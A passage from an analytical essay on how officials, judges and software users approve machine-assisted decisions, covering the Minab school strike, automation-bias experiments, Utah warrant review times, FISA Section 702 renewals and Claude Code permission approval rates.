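An official might not notice this imbalance on a screen. A building that an analyst checked last week and one that nobody has examined since 2013 may each appear as a marker with a proposed weapon beside it. CNN's sources said the databases carried warnings about old records, but it is not publicly known whether those warnings appeared on Maven's planning screen.

### A school inside an old outline

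Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound. By 2016 a fence divided them, and the school had its own entrance. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not connected to the official target database, and the note never reached commanders. Images from December 2025 show dozens of children playing in the yard.

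The Decoder reports that analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. Senator Tim Kaine (2026) made the same complaint in a letter to Hegseth, writing that after the analyst raised concerns, the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". If each reviewer only confirmed that the entry matched the previous one, repeated approval would have made the mistaken entry seem more reliable without anyone checking whether it was correct.

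The age of the images may not fully explain the mistake. According to The Decoder, The New York Times found that the military had used seven-year-old images. Images from 2019 should have shown the fence and the separate entrance. Albergotti notes that a fence between two buildings looks ordinary to anyone who does not know it is new, so reviewers would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared older and newer images. But the school was easy to find without satellites. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes years of public material about it, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

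The record may also have gone out of date because few people were interested in it. The New York Times reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees MIDB, had traditionally paid less attention to Iran's navy than to its missiles and to countries such as China. Trump then made the navy a top priority of the war, so a base that analysts had neglected became an urgent target.

The missiles struck between about 10:00 and 10:45, during morning lessons. Just Security reports that three strikes hit the compound. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and called their parents to collect them, and the next missile hit that room. The wider complex showed signs of at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres. An official who knew about the school could have removed it from the target area, or at least moved the attack on the base to a time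 when no children were there.

### Warnings to check again

Three people familiar with the approvals told CNN that senior officers had received messages that intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", according to Common Dreams' account of CNN's 7 July report. The warnings appeared in both MIDB and MARS, the newer system that should have replaced MIDB years ago. The officers approved the targets anyway. Two of the sources said they did so for "expediency" and that the decision had directly contributed to the strike on the school.

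Yuan (2026), summarizing the CNN report in Chinese for the Xinhua news agency, writes that Pentagon leaders kept pressing lower-ranking officers for targets in the last stage before the war and for weeks after it began. Analysts could not update thousands of records in time, so they started with missile launchers, aircraft and other targets that might move or posed an immediate threat to American forces. They left fixed sites for later and had not reached the base in Minab when the war started.

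It was reasonable for analysts to begin with the most dangerous targets. But it was odd for commanders to strike the base on the first day, when its record was at the back of the queue for checking. A fixed building would still have been there on the fourth day, after someone had looked at a recent image. Commanders may have had a military reason to hurry, because boats can leave a naval base, but that would also have been a reason to check the base sooner.

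The phrase "bypassed warnings" leaves some important details open. Nobody has said publicly whether a message named the Minab compound or only stated that many Iranian records were old. An officer cannot use a general warning attached to thousands of entries to identify which one contains a school, and people who see the same alert on every page tend to stop reading it. The number of flagged targets the officers refused or postponed is also unclear. If, for example, they held back 900 out of 1,000 and approved 100 urgent ones, they were exercising some judgment, but if they approved all 1,000, the warnings made no difference. CNN's sources gave no numbers, but they described the decision as a way to avoid delay, which makes heavy filtering less likely.

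Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure in the duty to take all feasible precautions, which Sari analysed for autonomous weapons. The warnings strengthen that argument, because officers who knew that a record needed checking and had the images to check it would find it hard to argue that verification was not feasible, unless waiting would have put American forces in serious danger.

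### How many people died

Estimates of the dead range from about 150 to more than 180. Some of the difference is between early and later counts, and much of it comes from relying on different authorities:

- Michigan Public reported at least 165 civilian deaths in March.
- Human Rights Watch gave the Iranian authorities' figure of at least 175, and matched some of the names on lists of the dead to body bags and caskets.
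- Iranian state media later counted 168 children and 14 adults, or 182 people.
- Bloomberg's investigation in September gave more than 150 dead, including 123 children, according to Vedomosti's *Bloomberg* (2026).
- A United Nations mission counted 157 dead and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, as EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports.

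The two counts of children differ by 45, which is too many for a few late deaths in hospital to explain. Iranian health officials cited by ProPublica also reported nearly 100 wounded, so some early lists may have counted some of the injured as dead. Even by the lowest count, this is one of the deadliest American mistakes involving civilians in recent decades.

### Old records, software or missing staff

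Reporters have given three main explanations for the strike. In March, most of them blamed people. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and called it "human error in wartime" (quoted in Klare). Albergotti's sources agreed, saying that the American military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas analysts had put the Minab base on a list long before. Albergotti thought using AI would probably have prevented the mistake, since a closer comparison of images or an internet search could have revealed the school.

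Bloomberg's September report, which cited officials involved in the internal inquiry, attributed a larger role to the software. According to Vedomosti, the report blamed old intelligence, late updates to satellite images and excessive trust in AI. EconoTimes adds that Maven had recommended the site as a target. The headline of Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, overstates AI's role, because the article also lists flawed intelligence, old images and staff cuts among the causes. The article also reports that the military relied on the AI system for work that used to take human analysts hours.

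The explanations are more compatible than the headlines suggest. Maven could recommend the compound because an old record lists it as a naval base and naval bases are a priority. That recommendation would follow from the record without any fault in the software. An officer who took it as new evidence that the site is a base would be counting the old record twice. This would be a form of automation bias, although it began with a human mistake years earlier.

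The later report is better evidence of what investigators concluded, because the March accounts appeared only weeks after the strike, when the inquiry had barely begun. But it does not establish how Maven affected the decision. The American military was already using target data 10 or 20 years old in Syria in the mid-2010s, so a hurried officer might have approved the same record from a paper list. The best evidence would be a log of what Maven displayed and how long the officer looked at it, but no such log is public.

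The third explanation is the loss of specialists in reducing civilian harm. Harici reports that Hegseth had cut Central Command's team from ten to one before the war. Wes Bryant, a former targeting specialist, had been a senior adviser in the Pentagon's programme to reduce civilian harm until about a year before the strike. He told ProPublica that he could not help thinking about what might have been different.

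A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much the cuts could have reduced the team's capacity to check targets. If checking a site against recent images and public maps takes half an hour, checking 1,000 first-day targets takes 500 hours. At 50 hours a week each, ten people could finish in one week, but one person would need ten weeks. The team also had other duties, and nobody has shown that its former members would have checked this compound. Still, the cuts removed people whose job was to look for civilians, just as the software increased the number of targets officers could approve.

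Jack Shanahan, a retired general and Project Maven's founding director, told the Los Angeles Times that a command must verify its own intelligence, and he does not accept old databases or new software as an excuse. He also said that targeting had declined as a career while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could hardly find people to do it. On that view, the commanders were at fault, but they were also relying on a workforce that had been shrinking for years.

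### An inquiry that stayed secret

The Pentagon began a formal investigation in March, after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault. A general from outside Central Command submitted a report in April. According to Cohen's mid-July follow-up for CNN, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Central Command kept the report and allowed only a handful of officers to see what the interviews revealed.

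Cohen also found that the military had not completed its usual assessment of the strike. The first two stages, which cover whether a weapon hit its target and what it damaged, took less than a week. A third stage, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency normally reviews all the relevant intelligence, had not begun by early July. One American official said the independent inquiry was meant to replace this third stage, and Central Command needed more time because the failures went back years. Cohen's sources thought the two reviews could have run at the same time. They pointed out that commanders were still launching strikes in Iran and could have used the findings to avoid repeating the mistake.

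In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed Bloomberg's account that the Minab report had been almost finished for months, and that Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to expect its release before the 3 November elections. It does not seem to have been published since, so almost all the public evidence about the approval still comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may be blaming another part of the process to protect their own.

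### Judging the approval

If CNN's sources are right, the approving officer knew, or had been told, that some of the intelligence was old. The officer almost certainly did not know that the building was a school. Military experts told Albergotti that a target identified as a school would have been removed from the list. It is unclear whether the officer knew that this particular record was old, and whether anyone had explained how often old records turned out to be wrong.

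There was probably enough time to check the Minab compound, but not every target. The United States and Israel chose the day the war began, whereas a Patriot crew in 2003 had a minute or less to decide. An officer could also have approved the recently checked targets and left the others for later. It is not known how many hours the officer spent on the list or whether anyone proposed splitting it this way.

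A target could not go on the strike list without a senior officer's approval, so that officer had the formal power to refuse. The reported pressure for targets would have made refusing difficult. There is no public evidence that any officer asked for a week to re-check old records, or that such a request would have been denied.

The evidence is worse for the officers on sensitivity to the merits. They would probably have refused a target labelled "school", so their approval was not entirely automatic. But a warning that a record needs checking also bears on the merits of a request, and according to CNN they approved the targets as if there had been no warning. They seem to have relied on the information in the records without considering how reliable it was, which comes close to rubber-stamping when the records are old.

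David Petraeus, a former head of Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision on Minab. Given how the approval process worked, he is very likely right, but that does not answer any of these questions about the quality of the decision. Nilza Amaral, a researcher at the London institute Chatham House, had warned during the war that approval could become "a mere formality" if officers simply relied on the machine. At Minab, approval may have become a formality partly because officers relied on an old record compiled by people.

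### A list of places and a rule for finding them

Anyone with a recent image could have found a mistake in the Iranian strike list before the officer signed it, because each entry was a known place. The mission envelope that the general approves for her forty drones doesn't list individual targets, so nobody can check beforehand whether one of them is a farm lorry. She can only test how well the drones distinguish lorries from launchers and limit where they may attack.

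An officer can also check a random sample of the list. If a fifth of 1,000 records were badly out of date, a sample of 30 would include at least one of them more than 99 times in 100. Finding one should be enough to stop the approval until analysts had done more work. But the same sample would have only a 3 per cent chance of including one particular school. Sampling can show that a list is unfit to approve, but it cannot replace checking each place before attacking it.

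The difference shrinks as the list grows. An officer who approves 1,000 targets in an evening cannot consider each one, and is in effect approving the method that produced them, including its rules on how old a record may be. A method that is wrong once in 1,000 times produces 13 wrong targets in a list of 13,000. The difference could almost disappear if officials approved a category such as "coastal radar stations" and let Maven add new sites to the strike list as it found them. There is no public evidence that the United States did this in Iran, where a person was supposed to review every target before a strike.

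The general's drones might have done better at Minab in one respect. A cruise missile flies to the location planners have given it, whereas a drone that searches for its own targets could have detected children in the yard and held fire, if its designers had programmed it to. But the drones would also need a map of where they could attack freely. If the general's staff based that map on the old MIDB record, the school would be inside the permitted area, and whether the drones spared it would depend on what their software recognised that morning.

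## West Point cadets and the public: who follows wrong advice

Nobody can rerun the Minab approval with a correct record on the screen to see whether the officer would have decided differently. But researchers can do something similar in an experiment by giving people right advice in some rounds and wrong advice in others, then counting how often they accept each. This directly tests whether people respond to the merits of the advice.

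Kahn and colleagues ran such an experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, who had taken the same test in 2022. All 702 had attended university and were 25 or younger.

### Ten aircraft

Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. A guide listed three features to check: the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had ten real rounds, with either 10 or 7 seconds to answer each. They could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer in the first five, but in the last five the picture completely hid one feature, so nobody could be sure.

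In most rounds, a supposed teammate then gave advice, and participants could keep their answer or change it. The teammate was either an AI or a human analyst, and either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through it. The experimenters randomized whether the advice was right.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer after advice | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| ...when the adviser was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
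| ...when the adviser was still in training | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, out of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, out of easier rounds where the AI was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The paper's descriptive tables show much higher switching rates across all rounds with advice, at 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for the public. Kahn and colleagues do not explain the gap. The later rounds were harder, but that cannot account for it, because harder rounds raised switching by only three or four percentage points in the full nine-country survey. In both groups the lower figure is about half the higher one, which could happen if the researchers counted switches in only half the rounds, or only switches towards wrong advice, and then divided by all the rounds, but this is a guess. On either set of figures, cadets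 changed their answers roughly 40 per cent less often than the public.

### Wrong advice accepted, right advice refused

The rates of 3.9 per cent for cadets and 9.0 per cent for the public understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it. They are based on 516 rounds for the cadets and 1,592 for the public, about the same as the number of easier rounds in which an AI gave any advice. The totals therefore seem to include rounds where the AI was right and nobody could have followed wrong advice. In rounds where the AI was wrong, by the paper's estimate, cadets followed it about one time in twelve and the public more than one time in six. The difference between the groups is probably real, but it rests on only 20 mistakes by cadets.

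These rates miss some of the harm. If a cadet misidentified the aircraft and the AI then agreed, the cadet had no reason to switch, so the round did not count as automation bias. The experiment also could not measure what happens when software fails to raise an alarm, because participants always gave their own answer before getting any advice.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected right advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. That conclusion is doubtful because the AI was right in only about half the rounds, so 45 per cent of all rounds is roughly nine in ten of those where it was right. That rate makes sense only if it includes people who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence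 in one's first answer.

### Was it the training?

Defense One (2026) gave West Point's teaching on AI much of the credit, writing that the academy's efforts "seemed to work", but Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove this. The cadets did score about twice as high as the public on AI knowledge, and were much less inclined to think AI more accurate than people. But Kahn and colleagues found that only being at West Point predicted who would follow wrong advice in their statistical model, while knowledge of AI and attitudes towards it did not. If lessons about AI had made the difference, the people who knew most about it should probably have done better. General military training or the academy's selection of its students could explain the result.

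The cadets were also better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to a well-tested teammate. In the model, practice scores did not predict mistakes either, which counts against this explanation, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Language models became everyday tools in the three years between the two surveys. The paper's defence is that recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology, but people's willingness to take an AI's advice may. The cadets were students, and fewer than half of those invited took part, for a tiny amount of course credit. Nobody's life or career depended on the answers, and the survey took about 12 minutes.

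Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, which Kahn and colleagues see as good calibration. Outside an experiment, a tested system should deserve more trust. In this experiment, the description had no connection with accuracy, so trusting the tested adviser gained the cadets nothing, though they had no way to know that. Whoever writes a system's description can therefore greatly change how often trained people defer to it. If the general's one-page plan says that the drones' software has "undergone extensive testing", she needs to ask whether anyone tested it on farm lorries.

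The earlier survey suggests that a little knowledge could make matters worse. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn analysed all 9,000 adults from the nine countries. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their own understanding. However, half of the advice was right, so people who switched more often did not necessarily make more mistakes. A human analyst described as well trained swayed the public most easily, so an official may defer to her own staff at least as readily as to software.

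### When there is nothing left to check

People deferred much more often in two experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants saw eight pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One picture then came back without its symbol. Participants said from memory which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them that mistakes could mean killing children.

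The robot said that it could be wrong, but it actually agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, the 135 people in the first experiment changed their identification 58 per cent of the time, and their accuracy in those rounds fell from 72 to 54 per cent. The 423 people in the second experiment changed theirs 67 per cent of the time, and their accuracy in those rounds fell from 65 to 41 per cent. A plain machine that gave its verdict in a text box was almost as persuasive as a humanoid robot with facial expressions.

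These rates cover only disagreements, whereas the West Point rates cover all advice. Random advice contradicts a person's first answer about half the time, so if people almost never abandon an answer that their adviser supports, the West Point paper's 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for the public become about 28 and 46 per cent of disagreements. Holbrook's participants still deferred more, probably because the symbol had disappeared and they could compare the robot's advice only with an uncertain memory. Those who changed their answers had earlier rated their confidence at about 50 out of 100, compared with about 66 for those who didn't.

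Participants were less willing to reverse their answer if they had first identified civilians, which suggests that they took the killing seriously. But they were students and people recruited online, and the researchers stress that the task did not resemble real military targeting. The researchers never told them whether an answer was right, so participants could not discover that the robot was useless.

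### How good advice weakens checking

Real systems are usually right, which can make people more likely to follow them when they are wrong. A headquarters would soon stop using software that was wrong half the time. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed research from health care and from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. They found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

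Suppose a program is wrong in 10 cases out of 100, and a wary officer catches eight of the errors, so two get through. Its replacement is wrong in only two cases, but the officer has stopped looking closely and catches neither. The strikes are no safer, because two errors still get through, and the officer's review now adds nothing. Most people would still regard the new program as a great improvement, and it does save a lot of work.

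Researchers have observed the reduced checking directly in medical experiments. Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi found that people prescribing drugs spent less of their time looking at safety information when software was helping them. When the software was wrong, those who checked less made more errors. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that people are least likely to catch a mistake when the system has generally been reliable, they are doing several tasks at once, and their shift is ending. The general reading a plan at one in the morning may meet all three conditions.

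The evidence on workload is mixed. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, neither interruptions nor more complex tasks affected the number of automation bias errors. Time pressure has more support. A review by Goddard and colleagues, summarised by Ethics and Psychology (2026), lists it among the conditions that influence automation bias, along with workload and complexity. The aircraft experiment cannot isolate the effect of time pressure, because its harder rounds changed both the time people had and how much of the aircraft they could see.

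*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, published in September 2026, describes a trial in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without conversational AI. They felt more confident and found the work easier with the AI, even when they changed a correct answer to a wrong one. In about a third of cases, their confidence rose without justification. An approving official's sense that she understands a plan is therefore weak evidence that she does.

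Goddard and colleagues thought that training users, holding them accountable and showing them information instead of a recommendation could each reduce automation bias. But according to the prescribing study, the remedies tested up to then, including those that encouraged checking, had achieved little. Removing the software may not immediately restore independent judgment either. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people who had classified samples with help from a biased AI kept making its errors after the help stopped.

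### Israeli personnel who distrusted the machine

The largest recent military experiment found algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July, researchers built a close replica of a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports that aversion was strong, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Aversion fell when the system explained its recommendations. A reader who summarised the paper's tables on the same page adds that participants who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes.

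This is hard to reconcile with the reported 20-second checks on Lavender's names in Gaza. The experiment may show how soldiers act when they have time and know researchers are watching. Nobody was shouting at the participants for more targets, and no commander had already approved the whole list. The officers in Gaza may have distrusted the software just as much but had orders to accept its output.

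Aversion does not prove good judgment, since it also leads people to refuse sound recommendations. Greater acceptance of an explained recommendation does not prove that people are judging it better, either. According to the study, explanations led to more thoughtful evaluations, but an explanation can also make bad information more convincing. At Minab, for example, software could have explained accurately that the official database listed the compound as a naval base.

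Researchers writing for the Australian Army Research Centre observed participants in realistic simulations that required moral decisions about lethal force, rather than surveying them. Their findings suggest that people working with a decision-support system may sometimes give its data no weight. If so, surveys that show participants a single piece of advice could exaggerate its influence.

### Advice on how many civilians to risk

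No picture can settle how many civilian deaths a commander should accept, as it might settle whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied that kind of decision with 62 American military cadets. For three months, 41 of them did command exercises with a talking robot as their assistant, and the other 21 had a human assistant. At the end, they chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. Sacrificing all the civilians would kill four million people in total, and sacrificing all the soldiers would kill six million.

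After the cadets chose, the assistant recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Thirty of the 62 cadets changed their answer. The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to protect civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed again. Only 16 ended up with their original answer. The robot was about as influential as the human. After the first recommendation, 20 of the 41 cadets advised by the robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 advised by the human.

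Since the question had no correct answer, this was not automation bias. Reconsidering after hearing an argument can be a sign of good judgment, and some cadets may have thought that the exercise required them to respond. But the study resembles the general's decision about her limit of two expected deaths per attack more than the aircraft test does. It suggests that the limit could depend heavily on which adviser spoke last.

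### From one aircraft to a mission envelope

None of these experiments asked anyone to set limits for later attacks or to renew limits already in force, and no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done so with serving officers. Their results apply best to the parts of the general's plan that resemble a single identification. She can check some of the plan herself, such as the total of eighty expected deaths. She is closer to Holbrook's participants when she considers how often the drones mistake lorries for reload trucks, because she has a confident recommendation and nothing to compare it with.

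She also sees her staff's limits before forming her own view. Participants in the aircraft and robot experiments had to commit to an answer first, which gave them something to defend. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring people to deliberate for a period before they receive an AI's advice. Before reading the request, the general could write down the largest area and the latest finishing time she would accept.

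More human checking is not always better. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, notes that the Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to stay off the controls during a catapult launch because the computer flies the launch more safely than they can. She argues that having a person oversee a machine creates a false sense of security, but that armed forces are unusually able to train and test the people who use their systems. The cadets' results offer some support for the hope that such training and testing can help.

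Even well-trained reviewers would let mistakes through if there were enough targets. An essay for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) treats how people respond to recommendations as a separate issue from how quickly and at what scale software produces targets. If one in a hundred recommendations had been wrong among the 13,000 targets in Iran, officers who followed wrong advice as rarely as the cadets did would still have approved about 11 bad strikes.

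A renewal may be the hardest case. By the tenth night, the general's earlier approval serves as her first answer, and her staff are recommending almost the same thing. The nearest equivalent in the experiments is the rounds in which Holbrook's robot agreed with the participant. In those rounds, people kept their answer about 98 per cent of the time, and their confidence rose by 16 points out of 100, even though the robot was agreeing at random.

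## Warrants, surveillance programmes and software agents: approvals that were counted

Judges who sign search warrants and programmers who supervise software make decisions as part of their jobs, and their computers log them, whereas volunteers in an experiment know they are being studied. Armed forces publish almost no comparable records, so civilian logs are the best available evidence of how people behave when approving requests is routine. Warrant records show how long an official spends on each request. Records from a surveillance law show what a court does when a broad permission comes back for approval every year, and data on coding software show what people do with a permission once they are used to it.

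### Three minutes for a search

An American police officer who wants to search a house usually needs a judge's approval. The officer swears to a written account of the facts, called an affidavit, and the judge decides whether it shows probable cause, meaning a reasonable basis for expecting to find evidence in the house. The target of the search doesn't know about the request, so nobody argues against it.

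In Utah, officers file warrant requests electronically, and the system records to the second when a judge opens each one and when the judge decides. In *Unwarranted Warrants*, de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025) used those records to study 33,465 submissions to 119 judges between March 2017 and January 2020. Excluding withdrawn requests, judges approved 93 per cent the first time and 98 per cent eventually. The median review took three minutes and three seconds. In 3,684 cases, or 11 per cent, the judge took a minute or less. The median for refusals was almost seven minutes, which suggests that judges expect to approve a request when they open it and slow down if something looks wrong.

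Three minutes is short, but a judge could read the facts of a typical affidavit in that time. The median approved affidavit had 979 words, and the facts of the case typically took up about half of that. An ordinary reader could read 465 words of facts in two minutes, which would leave the judge almost a minute to think.

More worryingly, judges spent little extra time on longer affidavits. The correlation between length and review time was 0.07, where 1 would be a perfect match. After adjusting for the judge, the district and the type of warrant, de Figueiredo and colleagues found that 600 more words added about a minute of review, though an ordinary reader would need two and a half minutes to read them. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a night-time, no-knock raid based on nearly 2,700 words of dense facts. Reading them all in that time would require about fifteen times the normal speed.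 Another judge spent 39 seconds on a warrant for a rose gold iPhone with a clear case and a broken screen protector. The warrant named no owner or address so, taken literally, it let the police seize any phone that fit the description.

Judges told the researchers that some requests are quick to check, such as those for blood tests of suspected drunk drivers, which are urgent and nearly identical to one another. But excluding those requests raised the median approval time by only 21 seconds, and excluding resubmitted requests raised it by three seconds.

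Utah's judiciary disputes the study. It said that it had warned the researchers about errors in the data, and that its own figures show an average of about 12 minutes per warrant, according to KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026). Much of the difference comes from the kind of average used. A few requests that judges left open for hours make the mean much higher but barely affect the median. The researchers' own mean was nine minutes, even after they dropped 17 extreme cases. The clock keeps running while a judge is away from the screen, so the recorded times are upper limits on how long anyone spent reading.

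### The case for well-prepared requests

Defenders of the warrant system argue that judges approve almost everything because officers rarely ask for anything improper. Officers learn what judges want, a refusal wastes their time, and in some districts prosecutors commonly check the drafts. The standard is also low, as judges in a 2016 survey equated probable cause, on average, with just under 50 per cent certainty. A careful judge who received only sound requests would have the same approval rate as one who signed everything unread.

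Comparing judges is one way to test this defence. Some Utah judges approved nearly every request, while colleagues in the same district approved fewer than 80 per cent. The stricter judges may have refused too many, but either way the outcome depended partly on who was on duty. Several officers told the researchers that they sometimes held a request until a judge they preferred came on shift. If officers saved their weaker requests for lenient judges, those judges should have refused more requests than their colleagues did, but they refused fewer.

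Nobody can check which judges were right, because the courts did not keep the text of refused requests. The researchers read 231 randomly chosen warrants that had been approved. They had expected most to be justified and a few not to be, and they found several with very weak grounds. They concluded that judges probably stop the most flagrant requests but miss subtler faults. The defence therefore seems right about the typical request, but judges review requests mainly to catch the exceptions.

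Judges spent about 13 seconds less per approval for each additional year on the bench, which could reflect either skill or habit. Judges who had been prosecutors were less likely than others to approve a request, as were judges with law degrees. Perhaps people who have seen such requests fail in court know better where to look for faults. If so, a general who has planned strikes may be harder to satisfy than one who has only approved them.

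A warrant usually covers one search, and the harm from a bad one is mostly a loss of privacy, but it can also lead to someone's death. In 2020 a Louisville judge reportedly signed five no-knock warrants within twelve minutes, and police carrying out one of them shot and killed Breonna Taylor in her home. Investigators later found that officers had lied in the application, though even a judge with more time might have missed the lie.

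Some warrant requests are urgent because suspects can destroy evidence, but suspects seldom study the rules for warrants and change tactics to defeat them, as an enemy army would. Suspects can also challenge a warrant afterwards by asking the trial judge to exclude what the police found, but this check is weaker than it seems. In an older study of 7,500 criminal cases, cited by de Figueiredo and colleagues, such requests succeeded in fewer than 1 per cent of the cases. Judges also rarely learn whether the searches they approved found anything, so they get little chance to correct their standards. The general could do better if her staff recovered the drones' recordings each morning and showed her what the drones had hit.

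### A permission that comes back every year

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act gave American officials something much closer to a mission envelope. It allowed them to collect the messages of foreigners abroad, with the help of American companies, without a separate court order for each target. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence could authorise this for up to a year at a time. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) explains that they first had to send the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court a certification and their rules for whom analysts may target, what they may keep and how they may search it. The court, which meets in secret, approves the rules but never sees the list of targets.

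The law set no limit on the number of targets. The intelligence director counted about 89,000 in 2013 and about 269,000 in 2023. The court repeatedly reviewed the programme's rules during those years, but analysts could triple the number of targets without breaking those rules.

Judges on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court take much longer to decide than judges in Utah. The government filed its 2025 certifications on 17 January and the court approved them in March, according to the court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). The staff of PCLOB, the federal board that oversees privacy in counterterrorism, reported in 2026 that outside advisers must now take part in every yearly certification case. These advisers can argue against the government, whereas nobody argues against a Utah warrant before the judge signs it or against the general's plan before she signs it.

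Critics have long called this court a rubber stamp because it refused only 11 of nearly 34,000 ordinary applications to watch a particular person between 1979 and 2012. Reggie Walton, then its presiding judge, replied in letters to the Senate in 2013 that the published figures covered only final applications. He explained that the court's lawyers questioned drafts before that stage, and the government often changed or abandoned them. The court kept count for three months that year and found that its questions or actions had led to substantive changes in 24.4 per cent of submissions.

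That is good evidence against pure rubber-stamping, since worse drafts did get a different response. It also means that a published approval rate can make a court look far more passive than it is. But the court was counting its own interventions, over one summer, and the figure does not distinguish a rewritten order from a corrected paragraph. It also does not show how many bad drafts the lawyers failed to question.

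There are too few yearly certifications for an approval rate to mean much, so the individual rulings are more informative. In October 2011 Judge John Bates refused to approve part of the programme. The National Security Agency (NSA) had been collecting whole bundles of internet messages in which only one concerned a target, which brought in tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year. The court had approved the programme several times without knowing this, because the government disclosed it only that spring. The NSA wrote stricter rules for handling the bundles, and Bates approved them in November.

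In 2017 the NSA stopped collecting messages that only mentioned a target, after it reported violations that had delayed the court's renewal for months. The following year Judge James Boasberg rejected the FBI's rules for searching the collected messages. FBI staff had run large batches of searches without good reason to expect evidence, and the rules did not require them to record which searches concerned Americans. The government appealed and lost on the records question. In 2019 the FBI agreed to keep those records and to write down a reason before reading the results of a search for an American.

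So the court could refuse, and sometimes did. Its weakness was that it relied on the government to report its own violations, some of which went on for years before anyone reported them. The collection also continued while officials repaired the rules. In practice, a refusal meant "yes, once you have fixed this", which is much easier for a judge to say than a plain no. The general could do the same by sending her plan back for a smaller rectangle.

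The yearly review does not catch everything that happens between renewals. An FBI tool let staff pick from a menu people who were in contact with foreign targets and look at their messages. The FBI switched it off after the Justice Department found that each choice amounted to a search of the raw data, according to Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026). Staff who thought of it as sorting had no reason to follow the rules for searching. The meaning of "activated against" was stretched in a similar way over North Vietnam, but here another department examined the practice and correctly identified it as searching.

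Officials also widened the programme openly. Congress allowed a new kind of certification, and in April 2025 the court approved its use against the international drug trade, according to ODNI, the intelligence director's office. This was not envelope creep, because legislators voted for the addition and judges ruled on it.

Expiry dates worked less well. Bloomberg Law's *Secretive Court Backs Extension of Spy Power as Law Lapse Looms* (2026), relying on three unnamed people, reported that the court renewed its approval in March 2026 until March 2027. Section 702 expired on 12 June, but the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* points out that authorisations already in force continue until their own end dates, so the surveillance could outlast the law by nine months. A deadline on the general's authority to approve missions would be similarly weak if her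 last approval could run past it.

Two months of review would be far too slow for the general, whose launchers may move overnight. A drone attack also can't be undone, whereas the NSA could delete messages it should never have collected. In both cases, the people affected seldom find out what officials approved. Criminal defendants can contest the surveillance if prosecutors disclose that they used it, but most targets are abroad and never hear of it. Even Congress had to press for information. The American Prospect (2026) reported that in May 2026 officials were still deciding how much of the court's latest opinion to publish while legislators debated whether to keep the law.

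### Ninety-seven per cent

Claude Code, a program from Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on a person's computer. It was built to ask permission before doing anything that could cause damage, which puts its users in the position of an official who must approve each shot. Users approve 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93 per cent and attributed this to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

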